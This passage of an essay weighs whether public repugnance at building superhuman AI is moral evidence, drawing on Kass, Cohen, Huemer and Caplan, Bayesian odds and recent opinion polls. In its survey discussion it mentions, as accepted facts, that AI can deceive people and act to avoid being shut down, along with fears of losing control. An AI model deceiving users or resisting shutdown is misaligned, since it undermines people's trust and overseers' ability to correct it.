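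With superhuman AI, this kind of learning would be harder and could do much more harm. One healthy IVF baby was good evidence about the next one, since the doctors would use much the same procedure. A well-behaved chatbot is weaker evidence about a mind far more capable than any of us. And if the people who fear losing control are right, nobody will get the chance to revise their opinion.

### Cohen's defence of attachment

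Bostrom and Ord count a preference for what already exists as status-quo bias only if it is inappropriate, whereas the sceptic assumes that it is a mistake. They mention an experiment in which students received either a mug or a large chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't irrational, but they insist that an ethical judgement requires more than reporting a fondness.

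The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that attachment to existing things could itself be a sound ethical attitude. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the statue were made of a unique material, and Michelangelo could destroy it and use the material to carve an Eve that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone, because someone who would make the exchange cares about beauty in general but doesn't properly value the statue.

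Cohen distinguished two reasons for keeping a thing. It has particular value, as *David* does, if it matters as the very thing it is and not just for the amount of beauty it contains. It has personal value if it matters because of its relation to someone, as when a woman keeps her wedding dress and wouldn't exchange it for a finer one. He thought both reasons applied to human beings, because they are valuable creatures of a certain kind and because "they are us". He wouldn't even want to eliminate all our bad traits, such as envy, since he suspected that some of them belong to the package we cherish.

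If Cohen is right, a sceptic can't dismiss unease about superhuman AI by showing that it comes from attachment, because some attachments are reasons to keep what we have. But Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the value of keeping something, and he thought that justice always outweighed it. Cures for people who are dying now might be a large enough gain, so Cohen's argument can't support the permanent ban that Hoel wants.

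Pugh and colleagues suspect that our intuitions about Cohen's examples depend largely on our shared history with the objects in them. If Michelangelo had finished the Eve this morning and wanted to break it up this afternoon to make something better, few of us would feel strongly about saving it. Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that because we grow attached to things that make up part of our lives, and severing the attachment hurts, we have a reason to favour those things over others that nobody is attached to. This argument gives people today a reason to resist a world in which machines surpass them, but it gives a much weaker one to their great-grandchildren, who would have grown up in that world and had no such attachment to sever.

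Cohen's argument is most convincing against people who want superior minds to replace the human race, an ambition Boyd attributes to some leading builders of AI. In that case, human beings are *David* and the new minds are Eve. It would be wrong to replace us with them even if they were wiser and happier.

It is less clear that the argument protects humanity's place as the most capable mind on Earth. If Michelangelo had carved a finer statue, Eve, from a second block of the material, *David* would no longer be the finest statue in Florence, but nothing would have been destroyed. Being the cleverest also doesn't seem to be part of what we are. If astronomers discovered a far more intelligent species in a distant galaxy, we would learn that we had never been the cleverest, but we would be just as human as before.

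People have also been attached to high ranks that were unjust. Aristocrats were, and so were husbands who thought that a wife should obey. The people ranked below them had a just complaint, and Cohen would say that justice comes before such attachments. Animals might have such a complaint against us, but a superhuman mind does not, because nobody has made one yet.

A defender of humanity's place can make a better argument by pointing to the practices that depend on it. Human beings now govern themselves, make their own discoveries and decide what to do next. These practices have long histories, and people care about them as participants. A distant species wouldn't disturb them, but a superhuman AI nearby might. Cohen's argument gives us a reason to protect these practices, but it doesn't follow that we must never build the AI. Cohen wanted All Souls, an Oxford college, to keep its identity,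 but not necessarily to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has installed electricity and plumbing without ceasing to be All Souls. Whether self-government could likewise survive a superhuman AI depends on what the AI would do, which nobody can determine from their attachment to self-government.

### Growing up with AI

If unease about AI came only from unfamiliarity, people would warm to it as they learned more about it. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believed that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Yet the share who described themselves as at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. People can overrate their own knowledge, but they are unlikely to have become less familiar with AI during those two years.

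Young adults' views of AI have worsened most. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who saw more harm than good was 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, so they had started to turn against AI while the country as a whole was still warming to it. They also seem to have developed specific worries. In a single year, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Those looking for a first job may have learned something relevant, or may just have read the same negative coverage as everyone else. Gallup's figures don't show which, but neither explanation has much to do with AI being strange.

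Age differences suggest the same. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey in which 57.4% of 18- to 25-year-olds thought AI very or extremely risky for society. The share was lower in each older group, falling to 44.1% among people aged 65 and over. If people were uneasy simply because AI is new, we would expect the oldest respondents to be the most worried, since they had lived longest without it.

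However, only 20.0% of respondents aged 65 and over expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society, compared with 30.5% of those aged 26 to 35, who were the most hopeful group and the second most worried. Perhaps many older people expect AI to change society less, for better or worse, than people in their late twenties and early thirties do.

These questions were about AI in general, and nobody has experience of superhuman AI. A defender of the novelty theory can therefore say, correctly, that superhuman AI is still strange to everyone, including young people who use chatbots every day. But then he can't expect familiarity with chatbots to cure unease about superhuman AI, and he won't know whether that unease fades until somebody builds it. The figures don't give Kass's allies much support either, because a graduate may be uneasy about AI because she thinks it will take her job,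 yet feel no repugnance at the making of a mind.

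## The middle view: repugnance as evidence to be tested

Kass would let widespread repugnance stand until someone rebuts it, and Kelly would give disgust no weight. Roache and Clarke took a position between the two in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance* (2009). They were writing about human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities above the normal level, and they thought the debate was stuck. Opponents felt that enhancement would damage something precious in human nature but had trouble saying what. Francis Fukuyama called it "Factor X" and admitted that he had no simple answer to what it was. Supporters didn't share the feeling and asked for reasons, which Kass thought was the wrong way to approach the subject.

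Roache and Clarke suggested treating the feeling as information that might be wrong. They said there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance", though they did not share Kass's faith in the wisdom of repugnance itself. On this view, someone who recoils from superhuman AI has learned something, possibly only about himself, and should find out what it is before relying on it.

They also thought Kass had caricatured the analytic philosophers he blamed for the decline of bioethics, since those philosophers appeal to intuitions constantly. In an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, you wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a dying violinist, who needs you to stay attached for nine months. Thomson expected readers to find the idea of a duty to stay outrageous, and she used that reaction against the argument that a fetus's right to life outweighs its mother's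 right to decide what happens to her body. She rejected a plausible argument because of an intuition, as Kass thinks we can do with repugnance. But the intuition then has to fit with everything else the reader believes, and an opponent can reply that most pregnancies don't result from anything like a kidnapping. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of intuitions, principles and factual beliefs "reflective equilibrium".

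### Trust until defeated

The most general reason to give repugnance any weight is a principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. Under this principle, if something seems true to you, you have at least some justification for believing it unless you have a reason to doubt it, called a "defeater". For example, a man who sees a cup on the table doesn't first have to prove that his eyes work. If he had to prove every source reliable before using it, he could never start, because he would need a source for the proof.

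Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks moral beliefs don't deserve this initial trust. As *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* summarizes his argument, moral beliefs are so often biased and disputed that many of them must be false, so a person is justified in holding his own only if he has some reason to think they are among the reliable ones. This disagreement makes little practical difference for repugnance at superhuman AI. We know that repugnance has misled people badly, about interracial marriage for example, so even someone who starts by trusting it has a reason to check it.

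In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) accepted much of the evidence that culture, evolution, emotion and self-interest distort moral intuitions, and concluded that we should screen them. He recommends relying on a large body of intuitions that fit together rather than on any single one. He distrusts intuitions that are peculiar to one's own culture, favour behaviour likely to spread one's genes, or favour oneself. In an earlier book, *Ethical Intuitionism*, he gave clear and firm intuitions precedence over wavering ones, but by 2008 he was warning against judging an intuition by its strength alone.

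One of the beliefs Huemer finds suspicious is that humans are far more important than any other species. Evolution would reward people for believing this, but it is harder to see why it should be true. Repugnance at being surpassed by machines invites the same suspicion, because the people who feel it would lose status. That suspicion does not apply to repugnance at making an artificial person in order to own it, since the people who feel it would be giving up a useful servant.

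Huemer also distinguishes reasons to believe the opposite of an intuition from reasons to stop relying on it. Evidence that evolution gave us our horror of incest would be a reason to stop relying on it, but wouldn't suggest that incest is permissible. Similarly, a successful argument debunking our repugnance at creating superhuman AI should return us to whatever we would have thought without that repugnance.

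### Caplan's four rules

Bryan Caplan, whose reply to Kass appeared on Econlib, offers more specific advice. He would discount repugnance in four situations:

- The thing is unfamiliar. Caplan's young sons fled when a film hero kissed the heroine, and he predicted that experience would change their minds.
- It involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body, as dissection does.
- Other people encourage the repugnance. A whole class will shout "Eeew!" at someone eating a chocolate-covered insect, though each child alone might be more tolerant.
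- We easily get used to it, as he thinks people did with IVF.

Caplan says human cloning fits all four. Superhuman AI fits them less well. It is unfamiliar, and writers like Hoel encourage repugnance at it, but software has no bodily fluids and nobody knows whether people would get used to it.

The rules are sensible warnings, but they can't show that a repugnance is mistaken. Our repugnance at torture is correct, yet it meets all four of Caplan's conditions. Most of us have never seen torture, it often involves blood, our parents and teachers encouraged us to abhor it, and people who work in torture chambers get used to it.

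Some of Caplan's readers found weaknesses in particular rules. One argued that unfamiliarity should count in favour of a repugnance, because we have had no time to develop a prejudice against something new. That goes too far, since people can dislike a thing for being new, but a new technology does lack a history of persecution. Another reader pointed out that repugnance can grow with knowledge, citing industrial slaughterhouses. People who learn how a factory farm works often like it less, and Caplan has no rule for giving such reactions extra weight.

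### Five tests

Taken together, these proposals suggest five questions to ask about a repugnance.

1. Does it survive accurate information?
2. Do people from different cultures, and with different interests, share it?
3. Does it persist as people become familiar with the thing?
4. Does it pick out a feature of the thing that could matter morally?
5. Does it have a debunking cause, one that would produce the same feeling whether or not the thing were wrong?

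People's moral views of cloning seem to depend partly on what they know about it. In a 2014 Gallup poll that did not explain cloning, only 13% of Americans called it morally acceptable. May gave his participants a short explanation first, and 37% of them leaned towards thinking it was not immoral. He suspects the explanation dispelled myths, such as the idea that clones would be mindless drones. But he let people choose a neutral answer, and his sample was not national, so we can't attribute the whole difference to information.

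Beliefs are harder to correct when repugnance has helped to produce them. Roache and Clarke describe two mental shortcuts that may make people too pessimistic about enhancement. People judge an outcome more likely when examples come easily to mind, and *Brave New World* is a familiar example. They also tend to judge an outcome more likely when they find it horrible. Someone who recoils from superhuman AI may therefore overestimate its dangers and then cite those dangers to justify the reaction. Telling him the facts won't help much if he assesses them in the same way.

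The question about interests resembles a rule for choosing juries. Huemer notes that no court would let the defendant's relatives or enemies serve, even though some of them might judge fairly. An illustrator who expects AI to take her work has a reason to dislike it. If an engineer with shares in an AI company recoils from the project despite his financial interest in AI, his reaction deserves more weight than hers, though hers isn't necessarily wrong.

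No one can test whether familiarity weakens repugnance at superhuman artificial minds before such minds exist, and the feeling may fade because people have grown numb. The most informative result would be repugnance that stays or grows as people learn more, as it does with slaughterhouses.

Asking whether a feeling responds to a morally relevant feature keeps the middle view from approving every strong feeling. In *Repugnance, Outrage, and Other Moral Excuses*, Giberson raises this problem for Kass and for the philosopher Michael Sandel, who thinks that outrage at price gougers points to a moral argument worth taking seriously. Giberson asks why that outrage should be significant when a parent's anger at a referee in a children's football match is not. If Kass and Sandel can't say, he thinks, they are only claiming that their own emotions are the reliable ones. The obvious answer is that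 price gougers exploit people in an emergency, while the referee merely made a mistake. With superhuman AI, "its makers would own a person" describes a feature that could matter morally, while "it has a creepy voice" doesn't.

It seems fair to ask that somebody should eventually be able to name the feature that provokes the repugnance, but not that everyone who feels it should do so on the spot. Roache and Clarke list difficulty in articulating an intuition among the signs that it may be misleading, along with inconsistency and conflict with one's basic beliefs. But this difficulty is a weak sign. McConnell and Kennett recall Huckleberry Finn, who can find only reasons for handing over the runaway slave Jim, yet keeps helping him out of a compassion he can't justify. Huck is right, and any modern reader can supply the reason he lacks. Roache later conceded, with Savulescu in *Enhancing Conservatism*,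 that supporters of enhancement are often dismissive of conservative values and understand their opponents poorly. An objection may sound inarticulate partly because nobody has tried very hard to understand it.

### A worked example

The tests affect how much repugnance should change our minds, and we can calculate the amount with the odds formula. All the figures here are illustrative, not measured.

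Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that creating superhuman minds is wrong in itself, and that people would recoil from the idea with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is again 1.5. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and multiplying them by the ratio gives odds of about 0.64, or a probability of about 0.39. On these figures, the recoil should make this person somewhat more inclined to think the project wrong, though still doubtful.

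The table holds 0.30 and 0.9 fixed and varies only the probability that people would recoil from something innocent. The last column gives the result if people had not recoiled.

| Probability of recoil if not wrong | Likelihood ratio of the recoil | Probability of wrongness if people recoil | Probability of wrongness if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
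| 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Most of the tests help estimate the figure in the first column. If well-informed people with nothing to gain or lose still recoil, and nobody can find a cause that would debunk the reaction, then 0.2 might be reasonable and the claim becomes more likely than not. If people recoil from nearly everything this large and strange, the figure is closer to 0.9 and the probability stays at 0.30 rather than falling, because a debunked feeling is no evidence either way.

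In the middle row, calm would have been stronger evidence than recoil. Recoil raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.39, but calm would have lowered it to 0.10, because the example assumes that people nearly always recoil from what is wrong. That assumption is too optimistic, given how many people lived comfortably with slavery. If people recoil from only 60% of wrongs and 60% of innocent things, the ratio is 1 and recoil provides no evidence.

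The result also depends on the starting figure. Someone who began at 0.05 would reach only about 0.19 even with a ratio of 4.5, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about superhuman AI.

### A million copies of one reaction

The likelihood ratios of different people's recoil can't simply be multiplied together as if the reactions were independent. If one person's recoil has a ratio of 1.5, two independent reactions have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which raises a probability of 0.30 to about 0.49. Ten would raise it to 0.96. At this rate, a poll of a few dozen people could settle almost any moral question, which is absurd.

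The multiplication is correct only if the reactions are independent. That means that, once we take as given whether the claim is true, one person's reaction doesn't help us predict another's. Otherwise, the ratio for the second person has to take account of the first:

P(second recoils | first recoils, wrong) / P(second recoils | first recoils, not wrong)

The upright bar means "given that". If the second person always copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the second recoil adds nothing. The same holds for everyone else who copies, so the probability stays at 0.39 even after a million copied reactions. The ratio is still 1 (0.8/0.8) if the second person follows the first only 80% of the time, whether or not the thing is wrong.

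People who have never met can still make judgments that aren't independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a woman called Dawn who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people tell it by how chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time. Dawn judges a chicken female, and the millions judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers about equally likely. The millions haven't copied each other, but they all used the same method, so we can predict the rest of their answers from one.

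Repugnance may well be like this. Even people who have never seen the same robot films could all recoil from superhuman AI because they share an evolved wariness of powerful strangers. Their agreement would then mainly be evidence of how widespread that wariness is.

Some philosophers think this reasoning gives too little weight to the number of people who agree. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that opinions can sometimes add support even when they are not independent. According to Barnett, Jennifer Lackey thinks so because a person who checks a source before relying on it adds support by agreeing with it. Barnett accepts that such a person's opinion can count. So if a woman got her horror of thinking machines from a film at twelve, and has since questioned it and kept it, her horror should count for more than a repetition of the film, and how much more depends on how well she questioned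 it.

Huemer gives an example in which agreement is strong evidence even though most of the witnesses are wrong. A detective separately questions six witnesses to a robbery about the getaway car's number plate. Two give the same number, and the other four give four different ones. The two are probably right, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to invent the same plate.

The example works because there are so many possible plates. People have only a few broad ways to react to superhuman AI, so two strangers could easily both recoil by chance. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if people from unconnected traditions, questioned separately, all objected to the same specific feature, such as making a mind in order to own it. Asking people exactly what repels them would therefore test public repugnance better than just asking more people.

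### Who scores the past?

The likelihood ratio depends on how often repugnance has been right, and that record is harder to compile than it seems. Caplan calls repugnance "habitually unreliable" and supports this with a long list of things people once found repugnant, including vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections and interracial marriage. But the list also includes Indian food and paying for parking, and one reader fairly complained that Caplan was mixing moral repugnance with other kinds of dislike.

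Caplan's list of false alarms can't establish how often repugnance is mistaken. We also need to know how often people recoiled from things that really were wrong, and how often they stayed calm about wrong things and about innocent ones.

Filling in the other groups requires moral judgements. Suppose historians pick twenty practices that were once new, ten that people recoiled from and ten that they accepted. A conservative judges that six of the first ten were wrong and two of the second ten. By her count, people recoiled from six of the eight wrong practices (75%) and four of the twelve innocent ones (33%), so the ratio is 2.25. A liberal judges that three in each group were wrong. By his count, people recoiled from half of the wrong practices and half of the innocent ones, so the ratio is 1. Although they agree on every historical fact, she finds that repugnance is fairly good evidence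 and he finds that it is useless.

Kass and Caplan are in much the same position. Kass says that when people calmly accept what they once found repugnant, it is "not always for the better", and he would count as losses some of the changes that Caplan celebrates.

Even when everyone now agrees that a change was good, the change itself may have produced that agreement. McConnell and Kennett quote Viscount Helmsley, who told the House of Commons in 1912 that it was close to nauseating for women campaigning for the vote to use force. They doubt that any conservative today would think votes for women contrary to human nature. But everyone alive in Britain today grew up after the suffragettes had won, and people tend to approve of the arrangements they grew up with. I think we are right about women's suffrage, but our approval alone doesn't prove it.

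The philosopher Sharon Street, whom Huemer quotes, states this worry in general form. She argues that if our moral judgements were contaminated from the start, using some of them to correct others is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Huemer has two replies. The first is the number-plate case, where agreement picks out the truth even though most of the witnesses are unreliable. The second is that we can often find a reason to distrust an intuition without making any moral judgement. Helmsley, for example, belonged to a group that would have to share its power if women got the vote. That fact about his interests gives us a reason to discount his nausea, whatever we think of women's suffrage.

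These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Knowing Helmsley's interests gives us at most a reason to ignore his reaction. To count it as a false alarm, we still have to judge that there was nothing wrong with votes for women.

One way to make progress is to use only the cases on which both sides agree. Kass accepts that surgeons rightly overcame their repugnance at cutting into bodies, and his critics accept that Montaigne was right to recoil from torture. Such cases give both sides a shared record to argue from, but the record is biased, because a repugnance strong enough to stop a practice also prevents anyone from discovering what the practice would have been like. If a ban on human cloning lasts forever, for example, nobody can learn from the lives of clones whether cloning is harmless or cruel.

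Future historians may face the same difficulty in judging our repugnance at superhuman AI. McConnell and Kennett describe Emily, a student who leaves a doctoral programme in chemistry because she feels restless and sad there. In one version, she later realizes that the programme didn't suit her. In another, she realizes that she had absorbed a stereotype about women in science, and regrets leaving. Her feelings when she left are the same in both, so her later endorsement can't show that it was wise to trust them at the time. Similarly, if somebody builds superhuman minds and our great-grandchildren are glad of it, they might have learned that we were wrong to recoil, or the minds might have brought them up to be glad.

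### Kass's objection to the tests

Kass could reply that the tests demand a justification, which he denied that anyone owes. He said that people's horror at murder or incest is not suspect just because they fail to justify it. McConnell and Kennett recognize that this is a strong reply, and they say that if judgements based on repugnance ultimately need justification, "we have abandoned Kass' view".

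The objection applies to only some of the tests. Asking whether well-informed people still recoil, or whether the recoil comes from their interests, tests how reliable the reaction is. People can pass these tests without giving any argument, just as a witness can pass an eye test without proving that he saw the robbery. Only the question about a morally relevant feature requires something like a justification, and other people can reasonably help to answer it.

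Some experimental evidence supports Kass's distrust of reflection. McConnell and Kennett cite a study in which people chose between five artworks, and those who thought carefully were more likely to regret their choice than those the researchers distracted. People who examine their repugnance at superhuman AI might likewise talk themselves out of something true. But someone choosing a picture knows pictures well and can soon find out whether she still likes her choice. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superhuman minds, and McConnell and Kennett compare untrained intuitions to a shark's instincts, which serve it well until it meets a baited hook.

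The conservative writer Yuval Levin worries instead that public argument may destroy a taboo. A taboo has authority because people revere it, and he thinks it "slowly ceases to exist" once they start weighing its pros and cons. He may be right. Parents who calmly discussed the advantages of cannibalism would weaken the taboo even if they concluded that cannibalism was wrong. This harm is a reason to leave some taboos untested when nobody seriously disputes them. Superhuman AI is different because companies are trying to build it and many people think they should. Levin himself concludes that conservatives in a democracy have to join the public argument. Roache and Clarke add that if opponents of enhancement refuse to argue, they will lose by default, because people in liberal societies expect the state to allow whatever nobody has given a good reason to ban.

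Kass sometimes claims less for repugnance than his essay on cloning suggests. In an interview in The Aquila Report's *Leon Kass The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, he calls it "some kind of wake-up call" and says that such passions contain "the germ of insight". Roache and Clarke could accept both phrases, though they would add that repugnance is sometimes mistaken.

### What a feeling adds to a reason

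A sceptic about repugnance will object that the feeling adds nothing to our final judgement. If we examine a repugnance and find no good reason behind it, we should drop it, and if we do find one, we can rely on that reason and forget the feeling.

The second half of this argument, the point about the smoke alarm and the burnt toast, has a standard form in probability theory. In the example from *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a garden sprinkler runs on 10% of nights. The pavement has a 9% chance of being slippery on any given night, and a 90% chance if the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night has learned something about the pavement, but once he knows that the sprinkler is on, he learns nothing more from the fact that it is night. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night, as knowing the reason is supposed to screen off the repugnance.

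This is right when we know the reason completely. But if we only suspect that the sprinkler is on, it still helps to know that it is night. We are often similarly uncertain about our moral reasons, because we don't know whether an argument is sound or whether we have thought of everything. Someone might find the argument against owning artificial persons fairly convincing and still wonder whether a contented servant is really a victim. If she imagines such a servant in detail, believes that it is happy, and still recoils, her reaction is some further evidence that the argument is right. Similarly, readers of Thomson's violinist example who can't say what is wrong with an argument can have good reason to reject it because of what it implies.

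The first half of the sceptic's argument is weaker. Failing to find a reason is evidence that there isn't one, but its strength depends on how long and how well people have looked. Huck Finn looked honestly for a reason and found none, because the people around him had taught him to look for the wrong things. People have thought about wrongs such as murder for thousands of years, so a new objection to some harmless act is probably mistaken if nobody can explain it. They have thought about superhuman minds for a much shorter time, mostly in fiction, so a person who recoils without knowing why may have noticed a problem that nobody has yet explained, or may only be reacting to films.

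## How many people object to superhuman AI, and what they feel

An argument from widespread repugnance fails if few people have the reaction or if what they feel isn't repugnance. Kass thought revulsion at human cloning was widespread, and wrote that it came "from the man or woman in the street and from the intellectuals". But before May, surveys had measured whether people thought cloning was wrong, not what they felt about it. When May asked about feelings, he found much less disgust than Kass had assumed. Similarly, polls on superhuman AI count the people who object but give little information about what those people feel.

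### Disgust at cloning

Only 11.5% of May's 226 participants named disgust before he showed them a list of emotions, even counting words like "gross", "creepy" and "eww". The share rose to 31% once they saw the list, but people who see "disgust" on a list may tick it without having thought of it before. Anxiety was more common than disgust, but the most common feeling was interest or curiosity, which 67.7% picked from a separate list of positive emotions.

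Hardly any participants felt disgust at cloning without also thinking it immoral. Of the 107 who thought it immoral, 59% (about 63 people) picked disgust. About 70 people picked it in the whole sample, which leaves only about seven of the other 119, or 6%. May points out that Kass's argument is meant to persuade undecided people, so they need to feel the repugnance too, but on these figures almost none of them did.

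The figures fit two explanations. Kass could answer that repugnance reveals a wrong, so anyone who felt it would judge cloning immoral and no longer be undecided. But people may instead have first decided that cloning was wrong and then picked a strong word to express it.

### How many people object

Bryson Gillette ran the most detailed poll on superhuman AI in September and October 2025. Its client, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the issue and drew a political conclusion from the results in the title of its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed, 64% thought companies should either never develop superhuman AI or develop it only once it was shown to be safe and controllable. That figure includes the 30% who said never. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

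The questions presented both sides. Respondents read that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and that critics warn of "extreme risks", and they rated six benefits and six risks. Between 61% and 66% called each risk a good reason to hold back. But every reason the poll offered against development was a risk or an effect on society, so the results can't show whether respondents felt repugnance.

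The answers about benefits are more revealing. Bryson Gillette also asked about "expert-level" AI, which would perform about as well as skilled human specialists. Of those surveyed, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, and 8% called this a bad reason. For superhuman AI, the nearest equivalent was ending disease, ageing and death, which only 58% called a good reason and 22% called a bad one. Some of the 22% may have doubted that AI could do this. Others presumably don't want anyone to abolish death, and they would object more if the AI succeeded than if it failed.

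More people would also rule out superhuman AI forever (30%) than expert-level AI (17%). This might mean that some people object to being surpassed, or it may only mean that they were more afraid of superhuman AI. Respondents had read that critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI.

Pollsters asked about the subject again in 2026, in several ways. In June, *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a second Bryson Gillette survey, which asked 1,000 registered voters in September about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. The news site Common Dreams reported that the polling firm Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill announced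 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

| Source | Position | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Never develop it, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A ban on AI more powerful than today's, if the alternative is mandatory safety standards | 21% |
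| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A ban on AI more powerful than today's, if the alternative is no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they control it | 82% |
| Mousicos, 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Common Dreams, 2026 | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |

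Anyone who wants to say that a fifth of Americans oppose superhuman AI, or that four fifths do, can find a figure here to quote. The 58% in 2026 also doesn't mean that opposition had fallen from 64% the year before, because the two questions were different. (Gallup found that attitudes to AI in general became cooler in 2026.)

The two results for a ban are the most informative. Support was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory safety standards than when it was no regulation at all. People who think an act is wrong in itself, as opponents of torture do, usually prefer a ban to safety standards. So most people who chose the ban over no regulation were probably worried about what unregulated companies would do. The comparison is imperfect because the ban was temporary and covered any system more powerful than today's. Someone could reject that ban because they welcome slightly better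 chatbots and still think nobody should ever make a superhuman mind.

A voter could be among the 68% who supported a permanent ban without objecting to a safe superhuman AI. Data for Progress asked about a package, so a voter who only wanted the pause might have supported all of it. And as Common Dreams describes the bill, it would ban programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down, which would not include a superhuman AI that people could reliably switch off.

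Other polls suggest that Americans mostly want companies to go more slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63%. People who say AI is developing too fast don't necessarily want it stopped for good.

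In a 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. That is a rough ceiling on the share who think creating it would be wrong even if it were safe, since anyone who thinks so should have given that answer. The true figure is probably lower, because some will have said "never" only because they doubt that anyone could make such a machine safe. Even a tenth of American adults would be more than twenty million people, which is a lot of people to dismiss. But even 30% is far from the near-universal reaction that Kass claimed for cloning.

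British polls are less useful here because they are about AI in general. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a series of public warnings about the technology in September 2026. The following month, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people worried especially about privacy and trust, but that half of them used AI every week. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five were not fans of the big AI firms. A person can hold all these views without having thought about superhuman minds. Even if Britons shared American objections to such minds, the agreement would be only modest evidence, since people in both countries grew up with many of the same films. Polls in countries with very different stories about machines would be more informative.

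### People who know more about AI

In a Bryson Gillette survey, people who knew more about AI were more likely to object to superhuman AI, which suggests that the objection doesn't come from ignorance. The survey asked respondents which of sixteen things AI could already do. Of those who got at least twelve right, 72% wanted companies never to develop superhuman AI or to wait until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The share was 64% among those who got eight to eleven right and 49% among those who got seven or fewer. The gap was wider on extinction, which 79% of the high scorers and 48% of the low scorers called a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

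So the objection seems to persist among people with accurate information, but the test itself accounts for some of the pattern. Two of its questions were whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who knew that it can do both scored higher and also had two more reasons to worry. Those are good reasons to think superhuman AI dangerous, but they don't support the claim that making it would be wrong in itself.

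Some low scorers may also have answered carelessly. They were less likely than high scorers to call the risks good reasons against development, but also much less likely to call curing diseases a good reason for developing expert-level AI (68% versus 91%). People who click through a survey without reading would produce both results.

People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert gave different answers, with 46% supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported it. Many of these workers would benefit from unrestricted development, so Huemer's advice to discount intuitions that favour oneself applies to them. It applies much less to, say, a retired teacher who has read a great deal about AI, but the self-ratings don't distinguish her from the engineers.

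People who think they know a lot about AI seem to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll published in March by the Quinnipiac University Poll, half of the Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited about it (12% against 3%).

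### Wrong to create, whatever the benefits

The University of Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues came closest to Kass's question. In October 2025 they asked 2,519 American adults how far they agreed with a series of moral statements about AI. When the statement was that it is wrong to create AI regardless of its potential benefits, 26.5% agreed at least somewhat, 49.5% disagreed, and 24% did neither. Similarly, 28.9% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 46.2% disagreed. More people (35.6%) agreed that it would be irresponsible *not* to create AI, given the potential benefits.

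Yet 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology "will cross boundaries that should never be crossed". At least about a third of all respondents expected AI to cross such boundaries but did not agree that creating it was wrong.

These people's views can be consistent. Someone can expect kitchen knives to be used in murders and still see nothing wrong with making knives. Respondents may have been thinking of particular uses, such as faked videos or automated weapons, when they agreed with the statement about boundaries. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they see. In this survey, 69.5% agreed that AI would have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable unintended outcomes.

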